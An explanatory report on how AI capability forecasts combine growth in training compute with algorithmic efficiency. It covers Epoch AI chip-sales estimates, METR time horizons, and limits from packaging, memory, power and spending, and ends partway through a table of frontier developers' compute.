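# Hardware Growth and Algorithmic Efficiency in Forecasts of AI Capability

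## What are the two drivers, and how do they combine?

Training an AI model means running an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. Models have improved over the past decade for two broad reasons. Developers bought more chips and did more arithmetic, and researchers found ways to get a better model from the same amount of arithmetic. Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability extrapolate these two trends, multiply them, and give the date when the product becomes large enough.

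### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train one model. In a forecasting model published in 2023, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI, put the largest training run up to then at around 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, but training compute is a total, so ten thousand chips running for 100 days provide the same training compute as twenty thousand of the same chips running for 50 days, if both groups stay equally busy.

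Forecasters care about this total because of scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. These formulas show performance improving predictably as training compute grows. In the version Epoch AI took from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a language model's error at predicting text is the sum of a fixed minimum and two terms that shrink with scale. Doubling the model's size cuts one term by about 21%, and doubling the training text cuts the other by about 18%. Each doubling cuts these terms by a fixed percentage, so people in the field describe growth in multiples.

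Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is not much use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The measure uses speeds from specification sheets, but performance on real workloads also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference (running a finished model) that includes both.

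### Whose compute?

Talk of "AI compute" slides between quantities that can move quite differently.

The broadest is the world's compute stock, meaning all AI chips sold and still usable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100e. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption, before counting server and building overheads. The estimate adds up sales without subtracting retired chips, which matters little while most of the stock is only a year or two old. It probably also includes some chips that had been delivered but not yet installed in a data centre.

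A single developer's compute is the part of that stock it can use. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers (the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability) do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI therefore separately estimates the compute each developer uses for research, training and inference. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes these estimates.

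A single training run uses less compute than the company has in total, and the compute that goes into a scaling law is that of the training run. If a company doubles its chips and uses all the new ones to answer customers' questions, the world's stock of compute and the company's both grow, but the training compute of its next model does not change.

### Putting a number on a better idea

Efficiency is harder to measure because a better idea has no natural unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express an innovation's benefit in terms of training compute. They compare a model's performance with and without the innovation, keeping training compute fixed at C. They then estimate C′, the training compute the old method would have needed to match the performance with the innovation. The compute-equivalent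 gain is C′/C, so an innovation that helps as much as using five times the training compute has a gain of 5.

One of their cases is Toolformer, a fairly small language model whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on benchmarks (standard test sets) of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so learning to use tools improved results on those benchmarks more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

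The phrase "on those benchmarks" seriously limits the claim. The same survey also covers InstructGPT, which OpenAI produced by training a language model further on human demonstrations and preferences. Its gain was above 3,900 at following instructions but zero on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make an innovation as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra training compute tends to improve performance on a wide range of tasks.

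Algorithmic efficiency is the cumulative result of these gains, measured by how little training compute a given capability needs. The word "algorithmic" is a bit misleading. In an essay for its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI counts better training data as well as better algorithms, so it prefers the term "software progress".

### Multiplying the two

Effective compute combines the drivers in one formula:

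E = C × A

Here C is training compute and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year, when A equals 1. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year. Its next model gets 4 times the compute, and by then researchers have cut the compute needed for any given result to a third, so A is 3. Effective compute is 4 × 3 = 12 times higher, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but matching the result with base-year methods would have taken three times as much compute.

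On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition. A factor of 4 is 0.60 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and a factor of 3 is 0.48, so together they make 1.08, which is a factor of 12. If both factors recur every year, their growth rates in orders of magnitude per year add, but their doubling times do not. Compute that grows 4-fold a year doubles every 6 months, efficiency that grows 3-fold doubles every 7.6 months, and their product doubles every 3.3 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) likewise treats a halving of the compute needed for fixed performance as a doubling of effective compute.

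In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI made an early estimate of the two drivers' combined effect. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell 25-fold over the same years. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, of which raw compute supplied about four fifths on a logarithmic scale. They called the estimate speculative, and it uses one image benchmark to represent the whole field.

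The formula also assumes that A is the same for training runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) drops this assumption and writes the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If an innovation reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3 in a small run and 30 in a large one, some of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas would come from using an old idea at greater scale, and efficiency gains would appear to slow if training runs stopped growing. E = C × A would still be a convenient way to describe the total, but it would not be evidence that the two drivers are independent.

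### Which efficiency?

The claim that AI gets several times more efficient every year is also ambiguous. It can refer to frontier efficiency, which is how much further a leading developer gets with its largest training run, or to catch-up efficiency, which is the fall in training compute needed to match a capability that another model has already reached. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) draws a similar distinction between a performance effect, where a fixed budget buys a better model, and an access effect, where a fixed level of performance costs less. The paper measures both effects in dollars, so they include gains from cheaper hardware.

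In a simple diagram with one curve of performance against compute, the same shift of the curve produces both effects. In practice, one can occur without the other. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. This makes it possible to match the larger model with little compute but, as Epoch AI points out, does not give access to higher capabilities at the largest scale anyone has yet trained. Catch-up figures can therefore overstate progress at the frontier.

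They can also understate it. Hernandez and Brown noted that their measurements start only once a capability exists, and so miss the breakthroughs that made it possible. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level at the board game Go could have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute. Forecasting new capabilities requires the frontier quantity, but the catch-up quantity is easier to measure. The figure in the title of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refers to catch-up progress, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by the growth of the largest training runs.

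The price of running a finished model can change independently of training efficiency. It can fall because chips got cheaper or competitors cut their margins, with no change in how anyone trains. It can also rise while training efficiency improves. One technique in the survey by Davidson and colleagues generates 100 candidate answers and has a second model pick the best. On a mathematics benchmark, this improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce.

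Mixing these quantities up can make estimates seem to corroborate each other more than they do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that all come to roughly 3- or 4-fold a year. One concerns training compute, another starts from prices and adjusts for competition and cheaper hardware, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic.

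### Thresholds, and the time horizon

Because effective compute is an input, a forecaster who wants to predict a date must choose a capability threshold, which is a stated level of performance, and estimate how much effective compute is needed to reach it. In its 2023 model, Epoch AI set the threshold at AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, estimated a FLOP requirement for it, and counted the threshold as met once projected effective compute exceeded that requirement.

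The simplest threshold is a benchmark score, which anyone can check, but a benchmark becomes less useful once systems master it. Hernandez and Brown counted 15 years before systems reached human level on a test of handwritten digits, 7 years for ImageNet's photographs and 9 months for a set of language tasks called GLUE. The automation of a job, such as software engineer or AI researcher, is closer to what most people want to know about, but it is so much vaguer that two observers could argue for years over whether it had happened. Scaling laws don't resolve this problem because they predict error rates, and Pilz and colleagues caution that practical capabilities may emerge abruptly while the error rate improves smoothly.

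The time horizon is an attempt at something in between. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them and had AI models attempt the same ones. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs many times faster on a graphics chip takes 8 hours. For each model they then fitted a curve:

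p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The fit gives h and the steepness β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length in skilled-human time at which the model succeeds half the time. Solving for p = 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, which is shorter by a factor of e^(1.39/β) if the logarithms are natural. For the models in the paper, that factor was between 4 and 6.

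A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

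The human completion times also need careful interpretation, because they are for people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An "8-hour task" could therefore take an insider about an hour.

By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker where the work called for judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,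 and its staff considered none of the results useful. A forecast of a one-month time horizon is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tasks it covers and whose working time the month measures.

### What outsiders can see

The case for treating C and A separately, rather than extrapolating capability directly, is that the evidence on them differs so much in quality.

Chips are physical goods, so outsiders can estimate the world's total stock. Factories with known capacity make them, a handful of companies design nearly all of them, and the biggest seller, Nvidia, reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses public accounts and press reports to estimate Nvidia's shipments, dividing its revenue by the price of each kind of chip. For the period through October 2025, it estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips, within about 15% of the 4 million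 and 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive had given. This method doesn't show how much compute an individual training run used, and developers often don't disclose it.

That secrecy also makes the efficiency estimates less reliable, because outsiders need to know both a model's capability and its training compute to work out A. The estimates Epoch AI collected for its essay have error bars running from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

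Inside access has not yet helped the public much. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. It concluded that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in compute was not the reason. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers.

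## How fast is AI chip production growing, and what could change the rate?

Outsiders can count chips better than they can measure algorithms, but estimates of chip growth still differ. Using data from January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every 7 months. In October 2026, it estimated that new capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. Over five years, 3.3-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 390, compared with about 98 for 2.5-fold growth.

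### Counting the sales

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists Nvidia's revenue from computing chips as $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, which ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Nvidia doesn't consistently break this revenue down by chip, so Epoch AI uses the company's remarks on its earnings to estimate how much of each quarter's revenue came from each model, then divides by price to estimate the number of chips sold. Google was the only direct customer for its TPUs until 2026, so Epoch AI estimates their production from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and has to assume Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, which depend on indirect evidence and a small number of analysts.

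Epoch AI's revisions give a rough idea of how large the errors in its estimates can be. According to its *Changelog*, new assumptions in January 2026 about which TPUs Google was buying raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, although the number of chips rose only 5%. In March, disclosures from Amazon led Epoch AI to cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Some of the agreement between Epoch AI's count of Hopper chips and Nvidia's own comes from calibration, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. When a bug fix pushed the estimate for two Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, above the number Nvidia had disclosed, Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back to about where it had been.

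Estimates of growth rates are more robust than estimates of production levels. If Epoch AI overestimates a company's shipments by the same percentage every year, the estimated growth rate is unaffected. Errors that change from year to year, such as using the wrong date for the switch to a new chip, can still distort it.

Epoch AI got the 3.3 by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of H100e sold each quarter, so it is strictly the growth rate of sales, although Epoch AI also presents it as the growth rate of total capacity. The two rates are the same if sales have grown at a constant rate for long enough. When sales growth slows, total capacity keeps growing faster than sales for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, so buyers took about 13 million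 during 2025. (The January figure of more than 15 million was lower partly because the data then covered only the first weeks of the last quarter.) If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add about 33 million, and total capacity will grow 2.7-fold to 53 million.

### Why an older series gave 2.3

An earlier Epoch AI series covered only Nvidia and showed growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Much of the gap arises because the older series stops at the end of 2024, so about two thirds of it precedes the surge in orders that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It also tracks the stock of chips, which in 2023 still consisted mostly of Ampere chips, the generation before Hopper. This reduced the effect of new sales on the growth rate.

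Leaving out the other chipmakers probably doesn't change the growth estimate much. In the newer data, Nvidia supplied about 61% of new computing power in the third quarters of both 2024 and 2025, so the amount it supplied grew at about the same rate as the industry total over that year.

The two series also disagree about years they both cover. In the older one, the stock of Nvidia chips grew about 1.7-fold during 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the newer one, in which Nvidia sold roughly 1.1 million H100e that year, four times as much as in 2022. The newer figures are the better guide to the boom years because they start from reported revenue.

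The October update is more useful for forecasting than either. The 3.3 average includes 2023, when new capacity grew roughly 6-fold as Nvidia's H100 arrived, and forecasts shouldn't assume that such jumps will recur regularly. Epoch AI also sees some sign of further slowing within the period since 2024. The slowing isn't statistically significant, and it may be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Google's chips show no such lull. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

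### What H100-equivalents hide

Epoch AI based the H100e on 8-bit numbers because it understands that major developers now use them widely to train and run models. The choice usually makes little difference, because a chip tends to run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. But there are exceptions, and if a chip were designed to be unusually good at 4-bit arithmetic, the H100e would not count that advantage.

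Memory is a bigger omission. Epoch AI's table counts the H100 and the H200 together and gives each a value of exactly 1, although the H200's main advantage is its larger and faster memory. Epoch AI says the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is typically the bottleneck, and less accurate for uses that depend on moving data in and out of memory. Using H100e to forecast how many AI systems the world could run can therefore produce a large error. Epoch AI's separate inference index shows the world's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in H100e grew 2.6-fold.

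Finally, some chips that have been sold are not yet running. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks. But the delay between sale and operation can be longer than installation, because Nvidia may book revenue before a cloud company receives the chips, for instance when Nvidia sells to a server manufacturer.

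A constant delay between selling chips and running them lowers the stock of running chips without changing its growth rate, but a lengthening delay slows growth. Suppose cumulative chip sales grow 2.5-fold in a year, but an electricity shortage lengthens the average delay by three months over that year. The stock of running chips then gets only nine months' worth of growth, a factor of 2.0.

### Splitting the growth into its parts

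The simplest estimate multiplies growth in spending by growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI reports that capital spending by hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) has been growing about 70% a year, and that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives growth of about 2.2 times a year, which is less than the 2.5 times observed since 2024 and well below the tripling in 2025.

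Epoch AI's quarterly table allows a closer look. Adding up all the chips in it for the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 gives three ways to split the same growth:

| Split | Quantity | H100e per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.25 → 2.70 million (1.2×) | 0.60 → 1.44 per chip (2.4×) | 2.9× |
| Spending on chips | $29 → $51 billion (1.8×) | 47 → 76 per $1 million (1.6×) | 2.9× |
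| Power draw of chips | 1.06 → 2.12 gigawatts (2.0×) | 1.28 → 1.84 per kilowatt (1.4×) | 2.9× |

The table uses the January data, from before the cut to Trainium2. Scaling down Amazon's numbers in both quarters would lower the product only to 2.8. The last two rows are slightly off because Epoch AI gives no price or power draw for an older group of Amazon chips that made up about 4% of the 2024 total.

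Spending grew by about the expected amount, but performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.3 on the historical trend. This is mainly because the gains arrive in steps. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, Nvidia's B200 gives about 1.7 times as much computing power per dollar as the H100, and its B300 about 1.5 times. The H100 became Nvidia's main product in 2023 and the B200 took over in early 2025. A 1.7-fold gain over two years averages 1.3-fold a year, which matches the trend, but buyers received most of it at once. The average also rose because Nvidia almost stopped selling the H20, a slow chip it had designed to comply with American export controls on China.

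Rising spending drove the 3.3-fold trend since 2022; performance per dollar improved too slowly to produce it. Nvidia's revenue from computing chips rose 9-fold in the two fiscal years after January 2023, or about 3-fold a year. That pace is much harder to achieve from today's level of spending than it was from a base of $11 billion.

Little of the recent growth in AI computing power came from making more chips. Nvidia shipped about 3% fewer AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but they provided almost 2.9 times as much computing power. Performance per chip somewhat overstates the engineering progress, because newer chips also draw more power and cost more. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but it draws twice the power and costs roughly $43,000, compared with $25,000 for the H100. A better measure for forecasting is how much computing power the industry gets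 from each unit of whatever is scarce.

### Packaging

Advanced packaging, the last major step in making an AI chip, is scarce. The dominant process is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), from TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side on an interposer, a layer with very dense wiring that lets data move between them quickly. The industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month; wafers are the round slices on which it does this work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, and says the supply of processor dies was not one.

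In presentation materials that Reuters reported on in May 2026 (carried by The Standard), TSMC forecast that its CoWoS packaging capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. It also projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, which works out to 82% a year.

Reports about the next two years suggest slower growth. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, relays claims in the Taiwanese press that TSMC will go from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028, or 41% growth a year. TSMC's 80% annual rate mostly covers earlier years, so the two figures are compatible, but a forecaster who extended that rate to 2028 would expect about 420,000 wafers a month.

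Other reports for 2027 are higher. Steady growth from 130,000 to 260,000 wafers a month would reach about 184,000 at the end of that year, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, cites market talk of at least 200,000. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* relays a forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher and research firm, that TSMC's customers will want 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, an average of 180,000 a month. Steady growth would supply an average of about 155,000. The difference may be unmet demand, since DIGITIMES expects TSMC's lines to be full, or the 260,000 figure may be too low.

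Chen adds that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Capacity in early 2027 is therefore mostly settled, but TSMC still has plenty of time to change its plans for 2028.

TSMC is also no longer the only option for packaging AI chips. DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027, with 14% of them packaged by other companies. Intel has a rival process called EMIB-T, which connects chips through small bridges embedded in the substrate. TecnoAndroid reports analysts' estimates that Intel's capacity will equal 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. If Intel's capacity in 2026 is negligible, adding its 2028 capacity to TSMC's 260,000 wafers a month raises capacity growth between 2026 and 2028 from 41% to about 52% a year.

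The packaging companies ASE and Amkor are expanding as well. DIGITIMES forecasts that demand for their CoWoS-like packaging will reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as much as in 2026. These wafers don't belong in the AI chip total, because DIGITIMES attributes the rise to two server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera. ASE and Amkor help AI chip production indirectly, by taking work that would otherwise compete for TSMC's lines.

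### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor. It holds the model's parameters and working data and delivers them fast enough to keep the processor busy. An AI chip designed around HBM can't ship without it, so extra packaging capacity raises production only if there is enough memory to go with it.

This limit has the least solid public numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a dataset on chip components that estimates how much of the world's HBM, packaging and advanced logic capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. These estimates cover only past capacity. For this limit, forecasters have no equivalent of TSMC's packaging plans from which to estimate a growth rate for 2028.

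Memory could become a tighter constraint than packaging. An index of capacity for running AI agents, which includes memory, has been growing faster than 8-bit computing power. If that is partly because each chip has more memory, demand for HBM is growing faster than the H100e count. Any forecast based on packaging alone assumes that memory suppliers will keep up, which is a substantial assumption because memory was already a bottleneck in 2025.

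### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC also makes most of the processors themselves, on wafers from its most advanced production lines ("leading-edge wafers"). The supply of these wafers was not the bottleneck in 2025, but it could become one as packaging capacity catches up.

TSMC projects that capacity for its 2-nanometre process and the following one, A16, will grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Its total output won't necessarily grow at that rate, because the new processes start from a small base and companies will move designs onto them from older ones. AI chips also share the capacity with phone processors and other products. Still, the figure suggests that TSMC isn't planning for wafer capacity to grow much more slowly than packaging capacity. If AI chips kept a constant share of this capacity and each wafer provided 35% more computing power every year, the AI computing power produced would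 grow about 2.3-fold a year.

Factory location also slows production somewhat. TSMC's Arizona plant can make advanced chips but cannot package them, so the company flies the wafers to Taiwan. It plans to start work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026.

### Electric power

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as the rated maximum of the chips inside, because of losses and other equipment in the servers and the building. On that basis, the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would need about 27 gigawatts once installed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* similarly says that AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use.

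Two of its trends show how quickly chips are becoming more efficient. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every 7 months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the second growth rate by the first gives 1.4 times as much computing power per watt each year, the same as in the quarterly sales table.

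If the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, its electricity supply has to grow about 1.8-fold a year. Developers have managed this so far, and they take less than two years to turn empty land into a working data centre. But five more years at that rate would bring the total to around 500 gigawatts, roughly a hundred times New York City's average consumption. If computing power instead grew 1.8-fold a year, it would need only about 95 gigawatts by 2030. Electricity supply seems to be a weak constraint for the next year or two but would become a strong one by the end of the decade, at least in the fastest scenarios.

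### Capital spending

Money looks like the most likely limit on growth in AI chip production after 2026. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that total capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The hyperscalers expected their spending to keep growing at about 70% in 2026. But this spending already consumed most of their operating profits, and Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw down savings.

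Another four years of 70% growth would take $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of current world output. That is possible if AI produces an economic boom, but it is not a sensible default assumption.

Published totals for this spending vary widely depending on what they include. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that AI infrastructure investment will pass $1 trillion in 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expects roughly that total in 2026. IDC presumably uses a narrower definition, so comparing the levels isn't useful, but its forecast implies growth of about 33% a year, less than half the hyperscalers' recent pace. Epoch AI also found that American investment in data centres, hardware and networking for AI amounted to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Its $1 trillion total would be about 3% of US GDP,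 but it includes spending outside the US.

Demand is not currently limiting growth in chip production. Epoch AI noted that the hourly price of renting a GPU (the type of chip Nvidia sells) rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Prices normally fall as chips age, so the rise suggests that customers wanted more computing power than suppliers could provide.

### From packaging to computing power

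The packaging figures give a simple way to project output. New computing power grows by the growth in packaging capacity multiplied by the growth in performance per packaged wafer. Taking 1.4 to 1.8 for the first and 1.35 for the second:

1.4 × 1.35 ≈ 1.9 and 1.8 × 1.35 ≈ 2.4

The 1.4 comes from the Taiwanese press reports and the 1.8 from TSMC's growth since 2022. The 1.35 is a reasonable assumption. If packaging grew about 1.8-fold a year while computing power grew 2.5-fold, performance per wafer must have improved about 1.4-fold a year, which is close to 1.35. The assumed figure also lies between the historical gain per dollar (1.3) and the recent gain per watt (1.4).

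The range of 1.9 to 2.4 could be too low if Intel and other suppliers add more capacity than the calculation allows for, or if TSMC expands its plans for 2028. If a new generation of chips improved as much as Blackwell did, growth in a single year would be well above the range. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, hardly more than Epoch AI's estimate for the same quarter of 2025, but they provided about 2.5 times as much computing power because the chip model had changed.

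This estimate would be too high if memory ran short or if server processors took a growing share of CoWoS wafers. Bigger chips could also make it too high. DIGITIMES's forecast implies that TSMC gets roughly ten AI chips from each packaging wafer. If designers use more interposer area per chip, each wafer yields fewer chips, and a 35% gain per wafer requires a bigger gain per chip. The calculation also measures only production, so it doesn't account for finished chips waiting for electricity or buyers running out of money.

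### A range to 2030

The scenarios below convert growth in sales into growth in the stock of chips. They start from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 13 million of which buyers acquired that year, and ignore chip retirements. The last two assume that performance per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year.

| New sales after 2025 | Stock at end of 2030 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
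| Grow 2.5× a year throughout | 2.2 billion H100e | 2.6× |
| Grow 2.1× a year throughout | 1.0 billion | 2.2× |
| Grow 2.5× a year to 2027, then spending stays flat | 570 million | 2.0× |
| Grow 2.5× a year to 2027, spending halves in 2028, then stays flat | 350 million | 1.8× |

Even the last scenario, a fairly severe bust, gives average growth of 1.8-fold a year. Much of that would come from two more good years, and some of the rest from better chips. Growth would be very uneven, with the stock growing about 2.6-fold in 2027 and only about 1.4-fold in 2028, so year-by-year growth is a better basis than the average for forecasting an event in 2029.

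It is therefore reasonable to expect the compute stock to grow about 1.8- to 2.5-fold a year on average from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, with faster growth early in the period. The upper end is slightly below the growth rate in the first scenario because that scenario requires both the 500 gigawatts and several trillion dollars a year. Growth could exceed this range if AI greatly accelerated the economy, or fall below it if a bust began in 2027.

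None of the companies and analysts above forecast the stock itself to 2030, so their positions in this range have to be inferred. Chip suppliers are near the top. TSMC's packaging growth to 2027 implies about 2.4-fold a year, and *Cloud AI to drive chip growth in 2027* (Liu, 2026) reports that orders are clearly visible for the next two to three years and that the market remains bullish through 2028 or 2029. Broadcom has joined two investment firms to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. These companies see orders before anyone else, but they also profit from optimism about demand.

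The lower end is closer to IDC's view. If spending grows 33% a year and performance per dollar improves 30%, new sales would grow 1.7-fold a year and the stock about 1.9-fold. The reported packaging plans for 2028 also imply that new sales will grow only about 1.9-fold. Epoch AI expected roughly another tripling in 2026, but it sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing rapidly after that.

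## How much of the new computing power reaches the most capable models?

A forecast based on effective compute needs the training compute of a single model, and chip production is several steps removed from that. A developer has to buy or rent some of the world's chips. It then divides them among serving users, running experiments and training the model it will release. The relationship is a product:

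training compute = operating stock × developer's share × fraction of its chips on the run × FLOP per chip over the run

If the total stock of computing power triples in a year, a developer whose share is unchanged has three times as much as before. If it then uses half as large a fraction of that for its next training run, the run gets only 1.5 times as much compute as the previous one.

### What the developers have

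OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, which allows time for installation. An installed H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, from the Blackwell generation, draws about 2.1 kilowatts but counts as 2.5 H100e. If OpenAI had used only H100s, 1.9 gigawatts would have supported 1.3 million of them. With newer chips included, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 100,000 at the end of 2023. OpenAI's computing power therefore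 grew about 4-fold a year, while its power capacity grew about 3-fold.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This method gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, almost the same as the main estimate, but 506,000 for the end of 2024, compared with 384,000 from the power data. Based on spending, OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2-fold in 2025, hardly faster than the world's stock, which tripled. Epoch AI reasonably trusts the power data more, because converting a year's spending into a year-end level takes extra assumptions. Still, the estimate of how much compute OpenAI has is more reliable than the estimate of how fast it is growing.

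Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Whether the disclosed power includes cooling and other building loads |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | How Google divides its chips |
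| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | The power figure comes from a memo by OpenAI, its rival |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | How many chips Meta uses to recommend posts and advertisements |
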